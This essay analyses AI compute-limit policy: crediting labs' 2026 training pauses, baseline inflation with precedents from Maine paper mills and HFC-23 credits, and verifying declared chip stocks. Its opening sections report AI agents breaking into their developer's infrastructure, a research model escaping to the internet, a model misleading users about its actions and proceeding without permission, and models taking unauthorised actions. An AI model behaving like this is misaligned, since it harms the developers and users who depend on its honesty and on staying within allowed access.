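Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, so these tests can be tried on real cases. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used in training, restored it with restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

Much of this would probably have happened under any rule, since a company whose own agents have broken into its systems has to secure them. No credit was on offer, so the prospect of one can't have caused the pause, and strictly speaking every voluntary slowdown of 2026 fails the additionality test for the same reason. A regulator could still decide not to penalise the companies for slowing down when it divides up a later limit. That would protect companies that slowed down early from a loss, whereas a tradable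 credit would let someone else use more compute.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, by the company's own figures, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop.

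These percentages are enough to work out the effect on the total. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and N is the allocation to other models, then

0.172 × N = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so N is about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class work was about a quarter of the reinforcement learning in the analysis. The restriction removed about 15% of the total from Astra, but the total fell by only about 2%. A credit for Astra-class compute would therefore reward a reduction more than six times as large as a credit for all the reinforcement learning in the analysis. A credit for the whole company's compute might reward nothing, because the figures leave out pretraining and customer service, which could have absorbed the remaining 2%.

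However, compute may understate a reduction's effect on capability. Researchers who had to use older models presumably learned less about the newest one, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some chips also moved to safety work. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested security and safety changes, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was increasing the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A scheme that counted all compute would count that monitoring against the company's reduction.

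OpenAI also postponed work that it later carried out. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments. A scheme that awarded credit at the end of August would have counted the delayed run as a reduction, while one that waited until December might have found no reduction.

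OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and had fixed the flaws they found, including one in a common data compression tool. Even if every chip had been idle for all 25 days of the two pauses, OpenAI's compute for the year would have fallen by only about 7%.

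### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without asking permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the September pause.

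OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra saved little compute, if any. The company had already built and tested the model, and customers who would have used it could use GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that this would involve further rounds of reinforcement learning, which would take more compute. OpenAI gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision, as Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes, so the plan could in effect be a postponement.

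Under a capability baseline, whether cancelling the release earns credit depends on which models count. A rule about released models might credit it, because it limited the capabilities available to the public. A rule about automated AI research would count internal models, including this one, which OpenAI still had.

Also, OpenAI probably would not have released the model anyway. A system that gives false reports of its own actions is a poor product, and the company faced a Senate hearing on rogue agents that week and a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general. OpenAI would have known how badly the model had done in tests long before any regulator did. If a credit had been available, it could have announced an ambitious release date for a model it didn't expect to release, then collected the credit for cancelling it.

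### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. The company stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on those models in the riskier environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks, during which the company built a classifier to watch for dangerous behaviour. By early September most of the training had resumed, but some environments still awaited staff review and others awaited a better version of the classifier.

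*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused only the work they couldn't trust. It says the paused training environments were plausibly much more expensive for Anthropic than the paused tests. That seems right, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the chip-hours for the paused work or explain how the company used the freed chips. OpenAI moved most of its restricted Astra compute to other models within a week. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool, so it could presumably do the same. On this evidence, a careful regulator would award no credits, even if the pause was a real sacrifice.

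Anthropic's later decision to move the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January is openly a postponement. Suppose a lab moves a run of 80 units from December to January. Its compute use falls by 80 in the first year and rises by 80 in the second. If the scheme credits the first-year reduction but doesn't deduct the second-year increase, a delay of a few weeks allows other companies to use 80 more units, and total compute over the two years rises by 80.

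The CDM had a related problem with newly planted forests, which could burn down after the credits had been sold. It issued temporary credits, which the buyer had to replace when they expired. An AI regulator could do the same for postponed runs, so that the buyer borrowed the 80 units and returned them when the run took place. Buyers would pay less for temporary credits, which is appropriate for a delay of a few weeks. The regulator could also hold the credits until the next period's accounts were complete.

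### Payments and limits that need no counterfactual

A government could instead reward companies for safety work it can verify. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and a tax reduction for customers who choose certified AI services. His model is the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which led drug companies that already had money to spend more of it on diseases they had neglected. Arbel sees similar neglect of safety in AI, and writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured but gave it 1 to 2%.

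Such a payment can still reward work that a company would have done anyway. That wastes some government money, but it is much less harmful than a false compute credit because nobody gains the right to use more compute. If the government tried to avoid the waste by paying only for increases in safety work, it would need a baseline again. The ordinary American research tax credit, for example, pays only for spending above a base amount.

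The main objection is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, since models that score better on safety tests are often just more capable. Arbel and a co-author have designed audits to address this. Arbel also argues that companies already have every incentive to fund capability research, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into it would make no economic sense. This is convincing about elaborate schemes but less so about relabelling, because a company could describe existing projects as safety work and collect the money at almost no expense, without changing what its researchers do.

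Paying for safety compute by the hour could encourage the activity it is meant to make safer. If 100 units of inference by a powerful model need 20 units of monitoring, the company pays for 120. If the government pays for the monitoring, the same inference costs the company a sixth less, and it may run more. Paying for published results, or for passing an independent test, would avoid this. The government would then have to judge the quality of research, which is difficult, but other scientists could examine the research too.

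If the aim is to reduce compute, a cap on total use is more reliable than credits. Under a cap, a lab that pauses for two weeks can sell its leftover allowances, and nobody needs to work out why it paused or what it would otherwise have done. If a regulator issued 300 allowances to Labs D, E and F, their total use would stay within 300, whatever they would have used without the cap. Lab D might still receive 30 allowances it didn't need, but Lab F would have to buy them before it could use 130.

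A cap has the drawback that a voluntary pause no longer reduces the total, because another lab buys the spare allowances. A lab that wants its pause to lower the total could cancel those allowances instead of selling them. If Lab B stopped all its computing for two weeks and cancelled the matching allowances, it would permanently remove about 21 of its 540 units from the total. The regulator would only have to check that Lab B had cancelled the allowances and stayed within those it kept.

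## Raising the baseline by real activity

Under a cap, each lab's free allowance can still depend on its baseline, so a lab that expects a cap gains by using more compute while the regulator is gathering data. Suppose Lab C uses 120 units in 2026 instead of 90, only because it expects 2026 to be the base year. An auditor who checks its records against the chips will find nothing wrong, because the records are accurate. This is baseline inflation, real extra activity that a company undertakes to raise its baseline. It differs from a false report, which describes activity that never happened, and from over-allocation, which can result from an honest forecast that was too high.

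If the regulator divides a fixed total of 623 units in proportion to each lab's 2026 use, the extra 30 units raise Lab C's allowance from 63 to 81, while Lab B loses 12 and Lab A loses 6. If each lab instead has its own limit and no total applies, Lab C's limit rises to 84, its rivals lose nothing, and total permitted compute rises by 21. If all three labs inflated their use by a third under the fixed total, every allowance would stay the same and the labs would gain no allowance from the extra spending.

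### When an extra unit pays

Let c be the net cost of one more unit of compute in the reference period, meaning what the company pays for it minus what the work is worth. If the baseline is an average of N years, one extra unit in one of those years raises it by 1/N. A required cut of r lets the company keep only 1 − r of that, so its yearly limit rises by (1 − r)/N. The limit lasts T years, and permission to use one unit for a year is worth p, the allowance price if companies can trade. The regulator may choose another period or refuse to count the unit, so the company also multiplies by q, the chance that the unit counts. Inflation pays when

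q × (1 − r) × p × T ÷ N > c.

In a five-year scheme with a 30% cut and an allowance price of 0.4c, a company that spends c on a unit that is certain to count gets back 0.7 × 0.4c × 5 = 1.4c if the baseline uses one reference year. If the baseline is a three-year average, the company gets back 0.47c, less than half its outlay. When the unit might not count, a company facing one reference year needs to think the chance that it will count is at least 71% to expect to break even.

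The formula leaves out interest. If the company values each later year at 90% of the one before, starting with the first year of the scheme, 1.4c falls to 1.03c and inflating the baseline is barely profitable. These results all assume that c is large, but in AI it may be close to zero because extra compute is useful in itself. Suppose a unit costs $12,500 a year and an allowance costs $5,000, which keeps p at 0.4 of the full cost. The table shows the return on each dollar of net cost.

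| Value of the extra work, as a share of its cost | Net cost of a unit | Return with one reference year | Return with a three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,500 | $1.40 | $0.47 |
| 60% | $5,000 | $3.50 | $1.17 |
| 80% | $2,500 | $7.00 | $2.33 |
| 100% | $0 | always pays | always pays |

The three-year average no longer deters a lab from inflating its baseline once the extra work is worth about 53% of its cost. A company normally adds compute until the last unit just pays for itself, so the next unit has a net cost near zero and almost any reward will make the company add a little more. How much it adds depends on how quickly the extra work loses value. If the net cost rises evenly from zero to the full $12,500 as Lab B expands by half, a three-year average makes it worthwhile for Lab B to add 23%. With a single reference year, even useless work is profitable, and only the supply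 of chips and power would limit the lab's expansion.

Motive is also hard to prove, because an AI company can give a sound commercial reason for nearly every chip-hour, and its managers may have wanted both the compute and the higher baseline. Regulators have had most success where the extra activity made no sense apart from its effect on the baseline.

### Two paper mills and a five-day baseline

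In 2007 New England's grid operator paid large customers to draw less power from the grid on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. It set each new customer's baseline at the average use in those hours over the first five business days, and paid for the gap between the baseline and metered use. The operator then updated the baseline with new data, but left out every day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut. A customer that offered to cut at a low price each day could therefore keep its first baseline almost unchanged.

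The paper mill in Rumford, Maine, generated nearly all of the roughly 95 megawatts it used. During its five baseline days, it ran its generator 30 to 40 megawatts below normal and bought the difference from the grid for $120,000, according to the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices American wholesale electricity markets. The mill then returned to normal generation, which looked like a large reduction in its grid use, and received $2,836,419 in about six months. A consultant, Richard Silkman, had designed the plan. Senior managers repeatedly asked him whether it was legitimate, and he told them it was.

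A smaller mill in Lincoln, Maine, did the same by buying an extra 3 megawatts. Meter readings in FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) show its purchases rising from 16 to 19 megawatts shortly before 7 each morning and falling back at 6 in the evening. The extra power cost about $10,000, and the mill received $379,016.

Rumford got back 24 times its outlay and Lincoln 38 times, which is roughly what the formula predicts. The reference period was five days and the payments ran for about 130 working days, so T ÷ N was about 26. Inflating a short reference period costs little, and the total payment grows with each day the baseline stays in force.

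Lincoln argued that its old generator was unreliable, that nobody had told it how to set a baseline, and that running the generator was a "pre-existing" reduction for which it deserved payment. FERC rejected all three arguments. The generator had suffered only five outages in the previous 15 months, apart from mill downtime and a planned overhaul. Lincoln had turned it down only in the hours that counted toward the baseline, although generating power was cheaper than buying it. A Lincoln witness testified that the mill probably wouldn't have turned the generator down outside the programme. FERC also held that fraud doesn't require a breach of a specific rule, so the lack of instructions was no defence.

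The punishments were much weaker in practice than on paper. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty, but it was bankrupt and paid $3,036,419 in all, only $200,000 more than it had received. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln's $5 million penalty became a claim in its own bankruptcy, ranking behind other creditors. FERC fined Silkman's firm $7.5 million and Silkman himself $1.25 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). They contested the fines, partly by arguing that FERC had gone to court too late, but lost that argument in January 2019, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case*. They settled in December 2020, 13 years after the baseline week, for $1,475,000 payable over seven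 years, as the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reported.

A rule change in February 2008 worked faster. The grid operator changed how it set the minimum offer price, which jumped from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour within days. It then accepted fewer offers, so baselines went back to following real use. Similar programmes still go wrong, though not always through inflated baselines. According to FERC, the gas company Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty over a Midwestern programme it took part in from 2017 to 2022. That programme also paid for the difference between baseline and actual use, according to Utility Dive, but National Law Review describes the offence as failing to cut use when the operator accepted Linde's offers.

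### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with more than 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Destroying it cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while CDM credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earns thousands of credits, according to Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, so a plant could profit by producing HFC-23 in order to destroy it.

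The best evidence comes from Russia, where plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in industrialised countries. Two projects at first used a method with safeguards against making extra waste, but dropped the safeguards in June 2011, retroactively to January 2010. Their waste gas jumped in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015, *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*). The same happened with sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. A third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose well above historical levels.

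Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, and little from higher output. An innocent explanation is hard to believe, because strong demand for refrigerant might lead a factory to make more of it, but doesn't explain why each tonne produced more waste just as the waste became more valuable.

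The evidence on CDM plants is more mixed. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. According to Carbon Pulse, a later study of 12 projects in China and Mexico by the think tank Resources for the Future found that some plants had raised output in 2001–04, the years that set their baselines, and received far too many credits. Other plants received too few because their baselines fell behind real growth, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Some of the early growth may have been ordinary, since the CDM approved its method for HFC-23 only in 2003.

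The EU and New Zealand banned HFC-23 credits from their carbon markets despite this reassuring average. The average probably wouldn't hold for AI. The plants with strict baselines joined anyway because destroying the gas was so cheap, while a lab that cuts its compute gives up something valuable.

### Reference years that began after the deal

The Kigali Amendment created an incentive to inflate baselines on a much larger scale. Countries agreed to it in October 2016, but the reference years for most developing countries began only in 2020, and those for India's group end this month. From 2024, the larger group's use of HFC refrigerants may not exceed the baseline. The limit then falls to 90% of the baseline in 2029, 70% in 2035 and 50% in 2040. Averaging the baseline over three years does little to weaken the incentive, because the limit lasts for decades. One extra tonne in a single reference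 year raises the baseline by a third of a tonne, which permits about 5.5 extra tonnes in total between 2024 and 2044.

The clearest signs of a response come from China, which makes most of the world's HFCs. Its government divided production quotas among companies largely according to their output in 2020–22. Chinese producers expanded during those years and sold R-32, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, at or below cost. In 2024, the first year of quotas, the price of R-32 more than doubled. One would expect companies competing for quota to sell at a loss while their output counted towards it and at a large profit afterwards.

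But a price war in an industry with too many factories would look similar until the quotas arrived. HFC use was also rising because countries were phasing out the older HCFCs and buying more air conditioners. The pandemic reduced trade in the same three years, and several smaller countries complained that this made their baselines too low. National totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

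Part of each country's baseline could not be inflated, because the treaty adds 65% of the country's earlier HCFC baseline, which was fixed years before. This makes it harder to distort the total by a large percentage, but a country still gains as much from each extra tonne in the window.

### Catch history and control dates

Fishery managers often divide quota by each boat's past catch. Once owners expect this, they have a reason to fish harder, keep old boats working or enter a fishery they would otherwise ignore. People in the industry call this "fishing for history". It is difficult to measure because owners also sell the fish, so an extra trip can both earn income and strengthen a claim to quota. Similarly, an extra training run can both produce a useful model and raise the developer's baseline.

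American fishery councils respond with control dates. A council considering quotas publishes a date and warns that catch after it may not count. The notice doesn't commit the council to adopt quotas or even use that date. It costs almost nothing to issue and works by lowering q.

The difficulty is that years can pass before the rule takes effect. Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas required participants to have fished between 1988 and 1990, but the government didn't issue the rules until 1993 or start the system until 1995. When excluded fishermen sued, a federal appeals court accepted that counting later years would have encouraged speculative fishing, though it thought the three-year gap came close to being unreasonable. On the Pacific coast, managers set a control date of 2003 for quotas that began in 2011. Companies that had since caught or processed more whiting argued that they had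 lost out to businesses that were no longer as active. A judge ordered the government to reconsider, but it kept the old years and the courts upheld the result. Those companies may not have been trying to earn larger quotas, but the rule against doing so still hurt them.

### How an AI company could do it

What an AI company would inflate depends on what the regulator counts. If the regulator counts chips on a single day, the easiest way to raise the baseline is to buy chips early. Suppose a chip equivalent to one H100 costs $30,000 and lasts five years. Taking delivery in December instead of March wastes about three months of its life, or $1,500. If the regulator counts chips on 31 December, that chip raises the company's limit by 0.7 units for five years, which is worth $17,500 at the $5,000 allowance price. If the regulator averages twelve monthly counts, early delivery adds only a twelfth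 as much, about $1,460, which is less than the $1,500 wasted.

Chips in unopened boxes don't add to a baseline measured in chip-hours, so a company that wants to raise it has to keep chips busy. It can fill idle time with low-value jobs, such as repeating old experiments or testing many variants that nobody expects to work. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, 7% of compute is idle, so filling all of it would raise chip-hours by about 7.5%. A larger increase would require renting or buying more chips.

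If a company's chips are already busy, bringing a training run forward displaces other work and leaves the year's total chip-hours unchanged. Bringing it forward raises the baseline if the company has idle or rented chips, or if the baseline covers only training or research. Suppose Lab B moves 40 units of research from 2027 into late 2026 and makes room by serving fewer customers. Its total doesn't change, but its research baseline rises by 40 and its research limit by 28 a year.

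A company that generates data before a freeze can keep the data for later use, a loophole that Lifland and colleagues noted. If the company's baseline is based on the months before the freeze, the extra activity also gives it a higher limit.

A company can also inflate its baseline by putting off an improvement. Two CDM methods for cutting nitrous oxide at chemical plants rewarded operators for leaving cheap improvements undone, and the scheme's board withdrew them in 2013 over this concern, according to Kollmuss and colleagues. An AI company could similarly delay installing software that makes its chips work faster. Each job would then take more chip-hours during the reference period, and the company could install the software afterwards.

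### Telling inflation from growth

Each method would leave traces, but an honest company could leave the same ones. In the table, utilisation means the share of hours that chips are running, not how fast they run.

| Conduct | Chip purchases | Power use | Utilisation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving training runs forward | Little change, or short rentals | Up before the period ends if spare chips are used, then down | Up, then down | A rival's release, or a model design ready early |
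| Buying chips early | Orders bunch before the period ends | Rises months later | Falls while new chips wait | Fear of shortages, tariffs or higher prices |
| Running low-value jobs | No change | Rises at once | Rises, mainly at quiet times | Better scheduling |
| Generating data before a freeze | No change | Rises | Rises, with more inference but no more customers | Normal preparation for the next model |
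| Postponing efficiency work | No change | Higher than necessary | High, but at a low fraction of peak speed | Engineers busy with something else |

Power records are useful because a utility keeps them and the company cannot easily alter them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so putting 20,000 idle ones to work could add more than 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. The records would help reveal whether a company had bought chips but never switched them on. They can't be used to tell a valuable training run from a pointless one, because both draw the same power.

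Inflated use is even harder to detect from annual totals, because honest growth is so fast and uneven. Lincoln's purchases had been steady at 16 megawatts, so a rise of 3 megawatts was obvious. But measured growth in AI compute ranges from a factor of 2.5 to 4 a year, so a lab at the bottom of that range could inflate its use by 60% and still be within it.

The timing of the activity and whether anyone used its output are better evidence. Lincoln's timing exposed it, because it turned its generator down at 7 a.m. and up again at 6 p.m. A lab's timing would be similarly suspicious if its extra jobs began when a bill named the reference period and stopped the week that period ended. An auditor could also check whether anyone read the results of an experiment or trained a model on the generated data. The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose would help, since they would link each research job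 to its code and to any further jobs or AI agents it started.

Even so, many honest experiments fail and much generated data ends up unused. Chips also sit idle for ordinary reasons. Larsen and Dean list downtime, new racks that haven't started work, and spares kept ready for breakdowns. It is suspicious if idle time disappears entirely for one quarter, because a well-run data centre keeps some spares. A company that only added 10% to projects it already wanted would probably escape detection.

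### What the defences cost

The surest defence is to use a reference period that ended before anyone expected a rule, which reduces q to zero. For AI, the last such full year is 2025, since the current debate began in July 2026. But a 2025 base penalises Lab B's growth and shuts out Lab C.

A compromise is to set the baseline at double the compute used in the first half of 2026. If Lab B's compute grew smoothly at its usual rate, its baseline would be 395 instead of 540, because a fast-growing lab uses most of its compute late in the year. The next table compares limits after a 30% cut, assuming Lab C opened in July.

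| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2026 | 182 | 378 | 63 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | about 170 | 277 | 0 |
| 2026, with growth counted only up to 2.5 times | 182 | 315 | 0 |
| Middle value of 2024–26 | 140 | 126 | 0 |

Under the half-year rule, Lab B loses 27% even if it did nothing wrong, while Lab A loses about 7%. A 2025 base would penalize Lab B much more. A regulator could top up Lab C from a reserve.

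Control dates are the easiest defence, and a government could publish one before it knows what kind of limit it wants. It should do so without warning, because announcing that a date is coming would start the rush the date is meant to prevent. Companies also have to believe that the government will keep to the date. With one reference year and extra work that is worth nothing, a company stops inflating its baseline once it puts q below 71%, but if the work is worth 80% of its cost, q has to fall below 14%. A three-year delay like Alaska's would make a date hard to keep in an industry that grows threefold a year. If the government then moved the date, companies would take the next one less seriously.

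Averaging the baseline over N years divides the reward for inflating it by N, but it also lowers the baselines of growing labs. It helps most when the extra work is wasteful and the scheme is short. Averaging twelve monthly counts within a single year is a better trade-off, because it keeps a lab from setting its baseline with a December buying spree and doesn't penalize a lab for having been smaller two years ago.

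Removing outliers would have excluded the mills' baseline week, which stood out against months of steady use. But an AI lab's use can also jump for legitimate reasons. Suppose a regulator ignores any quarter in which a lab grew by more than 50%. A lab growing steadily at 3.3 times a year grows about 35% a quarter, so all its quarters would count, but a lab that opens one large data centre may grow 60% in a quarter and have that quarter ignored. A lab that wants to inflate its baseline could grow by 49% every quarter and finish the year almost five times as large. The median of three annual values is harder to manipulate, because extra use in the latest year doesn't change it for a growing lab. As the table shows, though, using the median amounts to a 2025 base.

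A cap on growth penalises companies that grow fast for any reason, and it leaves slower-growing companies room to inflate their baselines. If the regulator counts 2026 use only up to 2.5 times 2025 use, Lab B's baseline falls from 540 to 450, and Lab C's falls to zero because it had no compute in 2025. Lab A used 260 against a ceiling of 500, so it could have nearly doubled its use just to raise its baseline, and all of that use would have counted.

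An anti-abuse clause would let the regulator disregard activity whose main aim was to raise the baseline, even if no specific rule forbade it. Because the test depends on purpose, it in principle leaves honest growth alone. FERC won on that basis because the mills' conduct had no other sensible purpose, but a lab could nearly always offer one. The clause also needs penalties that companies actually pay. Rumford's scheme would have made $2.72 million if nobody had noticed, and being caught cost it about $320,000 after repayment. The chance of being caught would have had to exceed 89% to make the scheme unprofitable on average. If Rumford had paid the full $10 million, 21% would have been enough. For AI, resetting the baseline would be quicker than litigating over a fine, and the lab would lose the gain at once.

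The regulator could also require a lab to maintain its level of use for six months after the period ends. Useless work would then cost 1.5c and return 1.4c, so it would no longer be profitable. This wouldn't stop a lab from raising its baseline if the extra compute was nearly worth its cost, and it would delay the limit by six months. It would also penalise a lab that paused for safety reasons during those months, unless the regulator made an exception.

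Any test that examines labs one by one will sometimes be wrong. If the regulator mistakenly treats a fifth of Lab B's 2026 use as inflation, the lab's limit falls from 378 to 302, and it has to turn away customers whose demand was real. If the regulator misses real inflation of the same size, Lab B keeps 76 units it shouldn't have. Under a fixed total, those units come from its rivals' limits, and without one, the overall cut is smaller than intended. A general discount for suspected inflation avoids singling anyone out, but it has no effect under a fixed total, because lowering every baseline by 10% leaves each lab's share the same. The regulator therefore has to judge individual cases, and newcomers are the most at risk of being wrongly penalized. Lab B can point to three years of steady tripling to show that its growth in 2026 was normal, but Lab C has no earlier record.

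## Checking whether a declared baseline is true

Lab C used 90 units, but it could have raised its baseline to 120 without running any extra chips by reporting 120. This is misdeclaration, which means reporting a figure that differs from what the company used or owned. It is cheaper than baseline inflation, where the records are true. It is also easier to prove, at least in principle, because an auditor can find the real number.

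### Which way each party wants to err

| Who declares | Rule | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Percentage cut from past use | Past use too high |
| A company | Credits for staying below a baseline | Past use too high, present use too low |
| A company | Cap on research's share of compute | Research too low, total too high |
| A country | Limit on its stock of chips | Stock too low |

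If a company overstates its baseline by a fraction o, a required cut of r becomes a real cut of

1 − (1 − r) × (1 + o).

If a country instead hides a fraction h of its chips and cuts the rest by the required fraction r, its real cut is r × (1 − h). With r at 30%, a company that overstates its baseline by 10% makes a real cut of 23%, while a country that hides 10% of its chips makes a real cut of 27%. The hidden chips are still the more serious problem, because no inspector watches them and the country can use all of them for whatever the agreement forbids.

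A high baseline is also easier to prove than a low one. A regulator can ask a company that claims high past use for the chips, invoices and power bills, and refuse the claim if the company can't produce them. But a country that claims to have few chips has no document to show that it owns no others.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if the items on it are as stated, and complete if nothing is missing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the audit of an AI company the same way. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland's best guess is that nearly every pacing proposal needs both checks. Even a rule that only delays the internal use of new models fails if the company can run those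 models on machines nobody monitors.

Checking that a declaration is complete is harder, because inspectors can't tell when they have searched enough. An inspector who finds all 100,000 listed chips in their places still doesn't know whether there are more in a building that isn't on the list.

North Korea's first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in May 1992, was incomplete. The country reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant and measured americium, which builds up in plutonium at a known rate after purification. They concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA thought the undeclared amount could be anything from grams to kilograms, and American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.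 When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Compute leaves no such chemical record. A chip that spent last year training a secret model looks much like one that spent it serving customers. The nearest equivalent may be the model itself. If it is far better than the declared compute could have produced, that suggests the developer left some compute out of the declaration. But estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency differ by a factor of two or more, so after a year the developer could plausibly attribute a twofold discrepancy to better algorithms.

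Checking South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material took about two years, even with a willing government. The country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared the material in 1991, but it didn't reveal the weapons until March 1993. To check for missing uranium, inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare what had gone in with what had come out. Their first calculations left an apparent discrepancy, but in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the balance was consistent with the declaration, given the normal uncertainty in such data. The check was possible only because the plant's records survived, although officials had destroyed many documents about the weapons. An AI regulator that may want a 2025 or 2026 baseline could order companies to keep their job logs and power records now, before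 anyone agrees on a limit.

A third case shows that a dispute over starting figures can block a deal even when the final level doesn't depend on them. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troops in central Europe, aiming for a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops on each side. In 1976 the Pact declared 805,000 ground troops, but NATO estimated that it had about 960,000. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count, or about 260,000 by NATO's.

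The starting figure mattered even though the ceiling was the same in both cases, because an army that can hide 155,000 troops before a reduction can also hide them afterwards. Some of the gap may have arisen because the sides disagreed about which soldiers in support jobs to count. NATO dropped its demand for agreed figures in 1985, but the talks still ended without a treaty, partly for other reasons. The treaty the two blocs signed in 1990 limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier to count than soldiers. Chips are likewise easier to count than chip-hours, so a first AI agreement between rival countries would do better to count chips.

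### Declarations and the gaps between them

Checking a baseline starts with a signed declaration that lists chips by type, site, owner and user. The declaration has some value even before anyone checks it, because it commits the signatory to a figure that later evidence can contradict.

Some chip holders would risk prosecution by making an honest declaration. After the US restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries bought large numbers of advanced chips and rented computing time to Chinese companies. According to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the November export rule, the US government now holds that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. A data centre that declared its Chinese customers from 2024 would therefore be admitting to a violation, as would anyone who declared smuggled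 chips. To get complete declarations, governments might have to promise not to use them in prosecutions. They could limit the reward for smuggling by recording smuggled chips in the inventory but leaving them out of the baseline.

Declarations can also be accurate but incomplete. If several firms or countries share a training run, every chip may appear on somebody's list without anyone having reported the run. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, separates the problem of attributing such a run from that of detecting a secret cluster.

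### Comparison with chip sales and power records

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can start from the makers' sales and ask where each chip went. Chips that appear in no declaration are broken, resold or hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this method to track new chips.

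Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is about 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock, if each chip performs like an H100. The range matters more than the middle estimate, because an inspector who can't tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips are missing can't certify that a declaration is complete.

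The effect of this uncertainty depends on the rule. Under a 30% cut, hiding 5% of the stock reduces the real cut to 28.5%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a run takes about 80 H100-equivalent-years at 40% of full speed, so 1,000 hidden chips could finish it in a month, and 140,000 could in theory finish it in about five hours. Enforcing the ban therefore requires a far more complete inventory than a percentage cut does, although it requires no historical baseline.

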